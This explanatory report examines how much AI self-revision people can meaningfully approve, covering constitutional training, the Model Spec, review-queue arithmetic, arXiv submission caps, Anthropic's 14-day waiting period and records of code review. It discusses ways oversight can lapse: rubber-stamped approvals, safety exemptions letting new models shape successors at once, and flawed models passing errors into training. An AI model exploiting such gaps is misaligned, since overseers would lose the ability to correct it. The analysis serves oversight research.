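# Limits on how many AI self-revisions people can approve

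## Rounds of self-revision and what human approval is for

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, acquires its knowledge and its values at different stages. Developers first train it to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. The resulting model can continue a sermon or a ransom note about equally well. In later stages, called post-training, developers shape how the model uses that ability, including which requests it helps with or refuses and how frankly it admits uncertainty. "Values" here means those dispositions, whether or not the model cares about anything.

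People once supplied most of the judgments for post-training by comparing pairs of answers and marking the better one. Developers then trained the model to give answers like the preferred ones. Models now make many of these judgments themselves, and some have contributed to the written principles on which the judgments are based. A *revision* is a proposed change to what developers train a model to value or do, whether through written principles, training data, instructions or training code. A *round of self-revision* is one cycle in which an AI system proposes or produces a revision and the result becomes the starting point for the next cycle.

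Human control over this process depends on a person saying yes at some point in each round. *Review* means examining a revision. *Approval*, or sign-off, means making the authoritative decision to let the revision take effect, whether or not anyone has reviewed it. A person can approve in a second a revision that would take a month to review.

### One cycle of constitutional training

Constitutional AI, which Anthropic has used on its Claude models since 2023, is the clearest example of how a model can help set its successor's values. People first write down principles in ordinary language. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) divides the rest of the process into two stages.

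In the supervised stage, the model answers a prompt, then critiques and revises its own response against the principles (Fortune, 2026). Suppose a user asks whether it is safe to stop taking a prescribed medicine, and the model answers yes without qualification. Given a principle about honesty, the model might write a critique noting that the answer depends on the drug and that the reply left this out, and then write a better reply. Developers train the model on the revised answers so that it learns to give similar answers on the first attempt.

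Reinforcement learning comes next. The model produces several answers to the same prompt, and an AI system ranks them by how well they fit the principles. These rankings replace the human preference labels, and training rewards the kind of answer that ranked high. The resulting model can then write the critiques, rewrites and rankings for the model after it.

No step after the first requires a person to read anything. Beltoft and colleagues nevertheless see an advantage for human governance. When developers train on thousands of human preferences, the values stay implicit in the data, along with the biases of whoever made the comparisons. A constitution states the values in a text that people can read, cite and argue with. That is a real gain, because people can approve a written text. But the model also learns from examples and rankings, and Beltoft and colleagues point out that the quality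 of these depends on the abilities of the model that made them. If the ranking model misapplies a principle, the error enters the successor's training even though the text people approved hasn't changed.

Anthropic's current constitution takes the model's involvement further. Published on January 21, 2026, it replaced a list of standalone principles with a long explanation of the character the company wants Claude to have and why. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists "several Claude models" among its authors, after five named people, but the credit doesn't specify which ideas or sentences came from a model. Anthropic's accompanying post, *Claude's new constitution*, adds that the company asked earlier versions of Claude and outside experts for input.

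According to Anthropic, Claude also uses the constitution to create data that can be used to train future Claudes: material that helps it learn the document, conversations in which the document might matter, responses that fit its values, and rankings of possible responses. People remain the constitution's lead authors, and Anthropic treats it as the final authority, with which all other training and instructions must agree. An approver can therefore check other training and instructions against a standard that stays fixed at least until the constitution is next revised.

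Askell and colleagues argue that people should remain able to correct the model because training is still imperfect. Any given version of Claude could turn out to have harmful values or mistaken views, and people need to find and fix those before they spread. They therefore ask Claude, for now, to prioritize not undermining this oversight, even above its broader ethics. This concern is stronger when a flawed model helps write its successor's training material.

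### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's counterpart is its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. On October 29, 2026, the company reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to use judgment where their instructions run out, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight, and gives this as the reason for the change. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both.

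Anthropic writes its constitution primarily for Claude. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says the Spec is written primarily for the employees, users, developers and policymakers who need to debate and decide on intended behaviour. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reads the Spec as a set of rules of action, whereas the constitution emphasises character and virtue, and he thinks the October revision widened that contrast. A reviewer can check an answer against a rule fairly quickly, while checking for good character takes longer and leaves more room for reviewers to disagree. However, rules are more likely to leave a situation uncovered.

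OpenAI also says that anyone at the company can comment on the Spec or propose an edit, that dozens of people have contributed text, and that a broad set of people from different departments approves the final version. It involves so many people because, it admits, nobody can hold the full set of behaviours, the training process and the consequences in their head. This limit applies even to the Spec, which is easier to read than anything else OpenAI will have to approve.

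### Four things a person might approve

"A human approved it" can refer to quite different objects.

| Object | How many | Size of each | What a reviewer can examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| A change to the written principles | Few | One word up to a whole reorganised document | The full text, before and after |
| A batch of model-made training data | Many | Often more conversations than a person could read | Any item, but rarely every item |
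| A change to training code | A steady stream | Often a few lines | The lines; their effect on the model shows only after training |
| A finished model | A handful a year | Billions of numerical weights or more | Mainly its behaviour in tests |

Changes to the principles are the easiest to review properly, because a patient reader can finish either company's document, though both are long. Mowshowitz compared the October Spec with its predecessor and published his commentary five days after its release. He found that OpenAI had moved the rule on controlling an action's side effects from "root" level, which users cannot override, to a level at which they can. It had also removed sections on loving humanity and being curious, which it described as retiring style guidance. Mowshowitz objects that love of humanity is not a matter of style. Whether or not he is right, somebody has to read the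 actual edits, because an approver who read only the summary would not have known there was anything to dispute.

Volume is only part of the difficulty of reviewing training data. Askell and colleagues believe that training a model on even quite narrow behaviour often changes its broader understanding of itself. Their example is a rule that Claude should always recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional, even when this does not serve the person. Claude might learn from this rule that it is the sort of entity that cares more about protecting itself from blame than about the person it is talking to. A reviewer who read a thousand conversations that follow the rule might pass every one, because each contains a sensible-sounding suggestion to see a therapist. If Askell and colleagues are right about how models generalise, the damage lies in the pattern across the batch, and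 reading more items at the same shallow depth would not necessarily reveal it.

A programmer can change one number in the training code that sets how heavily training rewards brevity against caution, or add a filter that drops certain conversations from the data, without changing the principles. A reviewer can read the changed line in seconds, but may need an experiment to work out how it will affect the finished model's values.

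People care most about the finished model, but nobody can read it through, so approvers rely on tests. Alongside its account of the Spec, OpenAI released a small set of test scenarios that tries to cover as many of the document's statements as possible. The company also lists reasons why a model may depart from a Spec that everyone has approved: training lags behind the text, can accidentally instill the wrong behavior, and cannot cover every situation, and a model can give right answers in training for reasons that produce wrong ones elsewhere. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI concedes its models "do not yet fully reflect" the October version. Even when a company approves excellent principles and generates data from them in good faith, people still need to judge the resulting model separately.

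### What people expect approval to supply

People want at least four things from an approval, and usually talk as if one signature provides all of them. The most obvious is catching errors. Approval also confers authority, by turning a change that some process produced into a decision by someone with the right to make it. It creates accountability, because someone has to explain the decision afterwards. And it provides a chance to stop, because the process waits for an answer that can still be "no".

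The purposes of approval can fail separately. An executive who approves a batch of training data without reading it provides authority and accountability but detects no problems. Mowshowitz found what he considers mistakes in the Spec, but as an outside reader he had no power to block them. If a careful review with all the right signatures finishes after the new model has generated its successor's training data, it offers no real chance to stop.

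Authority is the most contested of the four because it concerns whose approval should count. A critique in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that Anthropic's framing of the constitution overstates the document's legitimacy and plays down where the power to shape the model's behaviour really sits. Beltoft and colleagues, who have a publicly funded Danish model in mind, want citizens to propose and contest provisions, and want a joint committee of citizens and developers to decide on them. They insist that any such scheme state whether it only collects opinions or grants binding power. They also want losing positions kept on record, because nobody can check whether one group has captured a document if it preserves only the winners' text.

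Their simulation of that committee shows that error detection can fail for reasons other than poor judgment. In each of 100 rounds, 1,000 simulated citizens submitted a total of 20 new provisions, and the committee could decide 20 items. Citizens could also file claims that an existing provision should be labeled "contested", which joined the same queue. Each honest member of the 50-seat committee judged a provision's harmfulness correctly 85% of the time, which makes a wrong majority very unlikely. Yet with no bad actors at all, an average of 465 items were still waiting at the end, and only 77% of the harmless proposals had made it into the document. The result depends heavily on the settings, since new provisions alone used up the committee's capacity and every claim therefore lengthened the queue. Beltoft and colleagues accordingly call it a capacity-planning problem, separate from sabotage.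 The mechanism carries over to AI developers, but the particular numbers do not.

Most discussion of approval is vague about the rule itself. Mowshowitz points out in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that Anthropic's constitution does not specify who is in charge of changing it or who has to approve a change. He thinks it is far too early to make the text hard to amend, and would like a modest commitment instead. Anthropic would always consult at least Amanda Askell, one of the constitution's two lead authors, and the latest version of Claude Opus, one of the company's lines of models, about any change, and would announce publicly whenever it actively overrode either of them.

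The proposal is useful because it specifies who must see a change and what happens if they object. Against the four expectations, it provides a good deal of accountability and some detection of errors. Neither Askell nor Claude gets a veto, so authority stays with the company, and the chance to stop depends on how much Anthropic would dislike making the announcement. Claude would also have been trained on the existing text, which may make it a knowledgeable critic or a biased one. The rule covers only the written principles, the rarest and most readable of the four objects. Training data that pulled the next model away from an unchanged constitution would not trigger it.

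A developer could avoid these problems by approving one set of values and never revising it, but those values could become outdated as society changes. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models a population whose personal AI assistants pull users toward a stored picture of their past values while the society around them changes. When the assistants adapted too little, users and assistants could stay in close agreement with each other while both diverged from that society. The model concerns assistants learning about individual users, so it has little direct bearing on how a company should train Claude or GPT, but it illustrates why Anthropic and OpenAI expect to keep revising.

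AI systems can produce revisions faster with more computing power, while the time people have to examine them grows, if at all, through hiring and training. When revisions arrive faster than people can examine them thoroughly enough for the decision, approvers have to delay some, let some through unexamined, or have a machine do part of the examination.

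## The arithmetic of review capacity, backlogs and limits on pace

Suppose a team can review ten revisions a week. Revisions arrive at random moments, some take an hour to review and others two days, and none takes effect until the team has decided on it. The team's *review capacity* is the reviewer time it has in each period to examine revisions at the depth the decision needs, which here is enough for ten reviews a week. Its *backlog* is the revisions waiting for a decision.

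Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, has a short formula for the average time from submission to decision in this simplest case:

mean time to a decision = 1 ÷ (capacity − arrivals)

The formula assumes that revisions arrive independently at a steady average rate, that many reviews are short and a few are long, and that the team takes revisions one at a time in order. If capacity and arrivals are both measured in revisions per week, the answer is in weeks.

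| Arrivals a week | Share of time the team is idle | Mean time to a decision | Average number waiting or under review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 20% | Half a week | 4 |
| 9.5 | 5% | Two weeks | 19 |
| 9.9 | 1% | Ten weeks | 99 |
| 10 or more | None | No steady state | Grows without limit |

The last column comes from Little's law, under which the average number of items in a queue equals the arrival rate times the average time an item spends there.

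Waits become long even before arrivals reach capacity because the team cannot save idle hours from quiet weeks for busy ones. At 8 arrivals a week, it has enough slack to clear the backlog after a burst. At 9.9 it has almost none, so a 24% rise in arrivals makes the average wait twenty times as long. About one in twenty revisions takes more than three times the average. These figures describe the long run. At 9.9 arrivals a week, a queue that started empty would take many years to settle, so a team's early records would understate the problem.

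Near the limit, a little extra capacity greatly shortens the wait. If the team facing 9.9 arrivals a week could do eleven reviews a week instead of ten, the mean time to a decision would drop from ten weeks to less than one. Hiring therefore solves the problem for as long as the arrival rate does not rise.

Now suppose 20 revisions arrive each week. If the team reviews each one properly, the backlog grows by ten a week. After a year it holds about 520 revisions, which is a year's work, so a revision submitted then waits a year. If a round of self-revision takes a month, the decision arrives about twelve rounds late, by which time the revision has shaped many successors or become irrelevant. The team could instead keep up by reviewing half of what arrives. Its *coverage*, the share of revisions it reviews at the required depth, would then be 50%. It could also spend half as long on each revision,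 but if the original depth was necessary, this would only look like full coverage.

### Load that compounds

Arrivals in that example stay at a fixed rate. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, models institutions whose workload keeps growing because AI has made submissions cheap to write. He has patent offices, courts and scientific journals in mind. Proper review is possible, in his model, only if

V × L ≤ C

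where V is the number of items that need review in a period, L is the reviewer time each one needs at the required depth, and C is the reviewer time available. Suppose 60 revisions arrive each week and each needs five hours. The load is 300 hours, and 15 reviewers with 20 hours each can just carry it. If either the number of revisions or the time each one needs doubles, coverage falls to half.

Better AI doesn't necessarily reduce L. A reviewer has to identify what kind of statement a passage is (such as a factual report or an opinion), judge it by the standard for that kind, and then act on the judgment, for instance by drafting a reasoned rejection. Naito expects greater accuracy to reduce only the work of judging, and partly for the bad reason that reviewers who seldom find errors check less.

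Overload also distorts the feedback an institution gets, because it sees only the errors that its reviewers catch. Suppose 1,000 revisions contain 20 errors and reviewers catch 80% of them, or 16, and miss four. If the volume quadruples at the same error rate and hurried reviewers catch only 40%, they find 32 errors and miss 48. The team appears twice as productive because it catches twice as many errors, but it misses twelve times as many.

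Naito's main result concerns load that grows by a fixed percentage each year and capacity that grows by a fixed amount, as when an organisation hires the same number of reviewers every year. If the load starts at W₀ and grows at rate g, it reaches W₀(1 + g)ᵗ after t years. Capacity starts higher, at C₀, and reaches C₀(1 + at), where a is the yearly addition as a share of the starting capacity. The logarithm of the load rises by the same amount, ln(1 + g), every year. The logarithm of capacity rises by an amount that shrinks toward zero, because each new group of recruits is a smaller fraction of the existing staff. The load therefore eventually overtakes capacity, and does so only once.

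A team that has twice the capacity it needs and faces 30% annual growth in load will be full in 2.6 years if it hires nobody. If it adds 15% of its original capacity every year, it will be full in about 4.7 years, roughly two years later.

The paper's most useful distinction is between changing the *level* of load or capacity and changing the *growth rate*. More reviewers, better tools and a one-off cut in submissions all change the level. Naito calculates that at 30% growth, doubling capacity postpones overload by 2.6 years, and permanently removing 95% of the load postpones it by 11.4 years.

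The 2.6 years is the time a load growing 30% a year takes to double. If capacity is otherwise flat, doubling it delays a backlog by one doubling time of the load, however large the team was. Steady hiring on top of that lengthens the delay somewhat. If the load doubles every four months, doubling the number of reviewers delays a backlog by four months. Ten times as many reviewers would delay it by a little over 13 months, and removing 95% of the load would do so by about 17 months.

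Slowing growth from 30% a year to 15% multiplies the time remaining before overload by about 1.9. If growth stops while the team still has spare capacity, it never becomes overloaded. A fixed limit on submissions stops V from growing, but L may still rise if each submission gets longer or harder to judge.

All this depends on review capacity growing more slowly than the load. Naito's third corollary is that a load never overtakes capacity that starts ahead of it and compounds at the same rate. He doubts that trained people can provide such capacity, because the reviewing workforce would have to grow as fast as AI-assisted output. AI reviewers might provide it if their judgments can substitute for a person's.

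Naito acknowledges that the algebra is elementary. Real institutions may not follow these curves. He calls the constraint an uncalibrated hypothesis, and his simulations draw growth rates from ranges he assumed. He also restricts the argument to fields where anyone can submit. Where an institution controls its own intake, as with AI-assisted diagnosis by a fixed hospital staff, he thinks extra reviewing effort may keep pace. An AI developer resembles the hospital in this respect, because it owns the systems that produce the revisions and could have them produce fewer. But it has no such control over its competitors, so producing fewer may put it at a disadvantage.

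### When the next round has to wait

Backlogs build up at patent offices because applicants can file again without waiting for a decision on an earlier application. A developer could instead require a person to approve each round of self-revision before the next one begins. Revisions would then not pile up, but human review would limit the pace of the whole process.

Amdahl's law gives the size of the effect. The computer architect Gene Amdahl made the argument in 1967 about computers that split a task among several processors, and it applies to any process in which only some steps get faster. If a share p of the original time becomes s times faster, then

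overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

In a round that takes ten days, AI systems might spend nine writing the revisions and training the model, and people might spend one reviewing the result. If the AI work became ten times faster, it would take 0.9 days, but the review would still take one. The whole round would then take 1.9 days, making it only 5.3 times faster. Even if the AI work took no time, the round would still take a day.

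A mandatory review therefore limits the pace of revision, even if no one intended it to. It also becomes the most attractive step to shorten as the round speeds up. Halving the review would save 5% of the time in the original ten-day round but 26% in the accelerated one. The examiner's time is worth protecting, though. Naito cites evidence that patent examiners with fewer hours per application search less and grant more.

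### Limiting what reaches reviewers

Naito's own remedy, which he calls Flow-by-Flow, is for the institution to limit the work that enters review by count instead of by quality. Having people judge quality first would use up the review time that the limit is meant to protect, and an AI's judgments would themselves need checking.

For a patent application, the institution would count the claims, pages and cited references, and divide each count by the median for past applications in the field. It would raise any ratio below one to one, then multiply the three ratios to get a score. With equal weights, an application at twice the median on all three measures scores 8. An application with ten times the median number of claims and a fifth of the median pages and references scores 10. Without the floor at one, it would score only 0.4, and applicants could offset a very large number of claims with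 a short text.

The institution also caps its reviewers' total hours, at 100 a week for example, and carries unfinished work over to the next week. Ordinary submissions go straight into the queue. Those that score above a threshold, or exceed the submitter's allowance, enter it only after someone has given up some time. In Naito's illustration, a person with verified identity waits at an office for two hours multiplied by the ratio of the score to the threshold, so an application at eight times the threshold requires a sixteen-hour wait. He includes the example to show that a requirement people can't avoid by using money or computing power is at least possible. He doesn't recommend the waiting as it stands, since it would be hardest on disabled applicants and those in remote places.

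The cap ensures that nobody asks reviewers for more hours than they have, but it cannot guarantee a short queue. If demand compounds, the institution must admit a shrinking share of submissions or let the backlog grow. In Naito's simulations, the full design delays overload by a median of three years compared with only adding reviewers, but it loses that advantage in most runs if submitters learn to beat the score within about six years. By the tenth year of the median run, reviewers lack capacity for half of all demand under the full design, compared with 82% when the institution only adds reviewers.

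Counting works better for patents than for revisions to an AI's values, because a one-line change to training code could alter how heavily training rewards caution and would still get the lowest possible score. A cap on reviewers' hours would be easy to apply to AI revisions. Naito's rule that no single action may clear more than one submission would also be easy to apply, although a developer could hardly follow it while approving thousands of training conversations with one signature.

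The preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, has recently tried a simpler limit. Boboris (2026) reports in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Monthly submissions therefore grew by just under 10% a year for eight years, then by 40% a year for two. The September 2026 papers also generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators. Boboris explains that the effort of writing a paper used to limit how many one person could submit, and that AI tools have put that limit in doubt.

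On October 1, 2026, arXiv therefore began limiting each submitter to two papers a month. It calls the rule a stopgap while it improves its moderation and works out what good practice should be. Rejected papers also count toward the limit, as 闻乐 (2026) reported for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, because they still take up moderators' time.

arXiv still received a record 42,152 submissions in October, 4% more than in September, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). One month's figures can't show whether the cap works, because submissions might have risen further without it. The cap doesn't limit the total, since it doesn't affect people who submit one paper a month and any number of new people can join. It also applies to submitters rather than authors, and the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expected large collaborations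 to avoid the cap by having co-authors take turns submitting.

It is easier to add AI agents than co-authors. A rule that allowed each agent two revisions a month would not cap the total number of revisions if the developer could start another thousand agents. To work, a limit on self-revision would have to apply to the total, or to something that nobody can copy, such as calendar time.

### Anthropic's waiting period

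Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a limit of the second sort on November 30, 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out five principles for legislation on the most advanced AI: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators embedded in the companies, a general policy of pacing progress, and a speed limit on AI improving AI. The speed limit would be a *waiting period*, a minimum time between finishing a model and using it to improve later models. Amodei suggests starting with 60 to 90 days and letting a government agency lengthen this substantially.

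Anthropic has meanwhile adopted a 14-day version of its own. Amodei calls it an experiment and says it may grow longer, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. The most rounds a year that each period allows, in any one line of models, is 365 divided by the number of days:

| Waiting period | Most rounds a year if everything else were instant | Most rounds a year if everything else took 30 days |
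|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 26 | 8 |
| 60 days | 6 | 4 |
| 90 days | 4 | 3 |

With only a handful of models finished each year, a 14-day wait makes little difference for now. If the rest of a round takes 90 days, the wait lengthens the round by 16%. If AI cut the rest to two days, the wait would make up seven-eighths of the round. A fixed delay suits the problem because it has little effect when progress is slow and firmly limits the pace when progress is fast.

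The waiting period limits the number of rounds, but a developer can put as many revisions as it likes into each one. The team that reviews ten revisions a week could complete 20 reviews in 14 days and about 128 in 90 days. The waiting period itself does not require anyone to do these reviews, or to withhold the model if they go badly.

Anthropic's commitment covers models that advance the frontier of capabilities, and bars them for 14 days from research meant to make future models more capable. Safety and security work can use the new model at once, as Parekh (2026) notes in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*. Much of the work that shapes a model's values is safety work. The constitutional training material that Claude produces for its successors serves alignment, for example, so the wording appears to let a new model start on it on the first day. The exemption is reasonable, because a company worried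 about safety wants its best model working on the problem, but it may leave the rounds most in need of a human decision about values without any limit.

Older models can also keep improving newer ones during the 14 days, and a new model that doesn't advance the frontier doesn't have to wait. Amodei's proposed law would apply to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a developer that improved its models in many small steps might argue that the law never applied.

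Critics who want a slowdown think the numbers are too small. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports a forecast by the AI Futures Project, a group that models how AI development might accelerate. The forecast generously assumes that the law takes effect in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. A wait of 60 to 90 days would then delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. Lifland stresses that the uncertainty is wide, but still thinks the shorter wait is worth having, partly as practice.

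In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) estimates that if six more generations of Claude remain before a point of no return, waiting 14 days for each would add 84 days in total. He thinks six may be a gross overestimate. His argument is consistent with the table, because a limit on rounds per year can prevent a runaway acceleration but adds very little time if only a few rounds remain.

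### Arguments over pacing

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. Studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Present models do go wrong in ways that researchers can learn from, and he believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger if developers spent it on alignment. Limited review capacity is a more modest reason to slow down, since halving the number of rounds a year would give the same staff twice as many hours to review each one.

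Slowing down can delay AI's benefits, a concern Amodei feels personally because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Fist and Khan, at the US think tank Institute for Progress, warn that AI's possible benefits make any slowdown a drastic step. But they argue that limiting the automation of AI research for a time need not slow innovation overall, because companies could move people and computing power to applying existing AI in other fields. That seems plausible for medicine or robotics, where much useful work doesn't depend on the newest model, but people whose problems do depend on it could still wait longer for solutions.

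Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, suggests that a steadier pace might not even lose any time overall. He points out that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already set OpenAI back by weeks to months, and suggests that more careful work might have avoided some of this delay. Nobody has shown, however, that a waiting period would have prevented those particular setbacks.

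The objection about competition is harder to answer. Fortune (2026) quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, saying that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for the company to stop training models while its rivals continued. Competition probably also explains why Anthropic chose 14 days when its chief executive recommends at least 60, and *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, explains the gap the same way. Häggström rejects this excuse. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its rivals do. Someone who accepts his estimate of the danger could still ask whether one company's delay would postpone the disaster or only change who causes it.

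A law would bind Anthropic and its American rivals, but not their Chinese competitors. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei's answer is that the United States has other ways to hold China back and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Parrack puts the American lead in computing power at about nine to one, and estimates that a leading US lab with 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart might do research 1.9 times as fast. On that estimate, the US lab could work at a little over half speed and still keep level. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, add that slower American labs would leave Chinese companies with less to copy or steal. This helps only to the extent that Chinese progress depends on copying.

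Given these replies, a delay of weeks or months seems tolerable. But the replies don't apply to a delay of many years, which Lifland believes is necessary to make the risk very small. He therefore thinks a slowdown that long probably needs an international agreement.

The delay also might not last. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* concludes that a limit on the computing power used in training leads to a later burst of progress only if the limit suddenly ends or somebody evades it, and if progress can then largely catch up to where it would have been. A waiting period ends suddenly in every round. Engineers could spend the fortnight preparing experiments and have the new model start on all of them on day 15. That would recover some of the lost time, and reviewers would receive the resulting revisions all at once, which is the worst pattern for a queue with little slack.

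Somebody also has to check that companies comply. Anthropic has said that a meaningful slowdown would need several well-funded labs in several countries to agree, which the Council on Foreign Relations likens to an extremely complex form of arms control. According to Verdict, the company also concedes that "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos". Within a country, Amodei proposes using embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the access of an employee, like the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic has already let such evaluators in. They could see whether a new model was working on its successor, which an inspector outside the company could not.

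In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose limiting computing power instead. Companies would regularly disclose how they divide it between capabilities research, safety research, serving customers and other uses, and independent auditors would verify the figures. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay a runaway acceleration of AI research by a year, far longer than Lifland's estimate for the waiting period. Computing hours are easier to measure than intentions, but an auditor still has to decide which experiments count as capabilities research, and the same experiment can make a model both safer and more capable. A waiting period that exempts safety work raises the same question about every project that uses the new model, and answering it takes the time of people who understand the research.

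## What AI developers' records show about pace and human review

Applying this arithmetic to a real developer requires knowing how many revisions arrive each week and how many hours people spend reading them. Developers publish a fair amount about output but very little about reading time. The best records concern code, because software teams usually have a colleague check a change before merging it (adding it to the shared codebase).

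### Code and its reviewers at Anthropic

As of May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into production, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published that June. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company previewed Claude Code, a *coding agent* (a system in which a model edits files and runs commands itself). The 80% figure counts lines that the company can trace to Claude. It is probably a little low, because the tracing has gaps and software generated some of the remaining lines automatically. The company's leaders have quoted 90% or more, but their figures include scripts and experimental code.

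The typical engineer merged eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines measure quantity and not quality. But quantity matters a good deal to reviewers, who have to read the padding too if they are to review a change properly. If an engineer spent an hour a day reading code in 2024, reading eight times as many lines at the same pace would take eight hours a day.

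In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that together cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer overseeing the work estimated that a person would have needed four years to do it. Reading 800 fixes at 15 minutes each would take 200 hours, more than a month of full-time work. Anthropic doesn't say how closely anyone read them.

The company says that human code review "has become a new bottleneck", and it cites Amdahl's law. But it doesn't report the queue length, the waiting time or the share of changes that a person reads in full. The word "bottleneck" suggests that changes wait for reviewers, but the record doesn't rule out that reviewers skim them instead. An automated Claude reviewer now also reads every proposed change.

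One of Anthropic's quality measures has a related weakness. Another copy of Claude scores Claude's sessions and counts one as a success if the agent clearly finished the task without needing corrections, but people who have stopped looking closely also make fewer corrections. Anthropic's staff have corrected or taken over from Claude less and less often over the past year, and Claude's success rate on the most open-ended tasks reached 76% in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. Inattention could explain some of that rise, but probably not most of it, since models improved just as sharply on public tests that check their code automatically.

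### Google DeepMind's 88%

Google DeepMind's figures appear at first to contradict Anthropic's. The main findings on AI research in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, are that AI has not significantly sped up the process from end to end, and that people remain involved though AI has automated some parts. The technology outlet Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, although AI wrote most of the production code.

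Anthropic counts who wrote each line, while Google counts whether a person had a part in each change, so both figures could be true of the same company. If an engineer describes a bug to an agent and accepts whatever it returns, the engineer has steered the change, but the agent has written all of it. Neither figure measures review, because a person can steer a change without reading it.

About six weeks after the report, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression. In *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026), he called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities and credited it with the faster release schedule. Google had released four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18, according to Faisal's *DeepMind Says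 Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (2026). Both statements could be true if AI helped with particular steps but the overall trend had not yet changed by October. However, a company also has reasons to play down its automation in a safety report and to play it up in a newspaper interview.

### How much faster the models improve

Code output can rise without whole rounds of revision getting faster. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, studied a closer measure, how quickly Anthropic's models improve. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use.

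The measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and that October, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. METR settled on "around twice" the earlier pace for well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

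It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) does not explain the acceleration.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by disclosing that Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this was because the material could speed up other developers. That reason is sensible if the acceleration is real, but the redactions leave readers relying on METR's judgment. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

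Anthropic's staff give a higher figure. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on the company's research teams, the median respondent estimated producing four times as much with its newest model as without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. In a May review of one of the company's risk reports, METR (2026) judged a similar staff survey weak evidence, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions, and because people are bad at this kind of estimate.

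An eightfold increase in code, perhaps a fourfold increase in output and a doubling of the rate of improvement are plausible together. Their baselines differ, so ratios between them are unreliable. But if the amount of code grows much faster than the rate of model improvement, each improvement comes with more code than before, and a reviewer has more to read per round even if the rounds speed up only modestly.

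### What users do with permission requests

By default, Claude Code asks the user's permission before actions such as running a command. Users allow 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026). That figure alone doesn't show that users are careless, because a perfectly attentive user would also allow 93% of requests if that share were harmless. Distinguishing careless users from attentive ones would require data on how they responded to harmful requests.

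Users can also switch off approval requests and let the agent approve its own actions. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users did this in about 20% of sessions and the most experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this to mean that people stop checking each action in advance and start watching the work, stepping in when something looks wrong.

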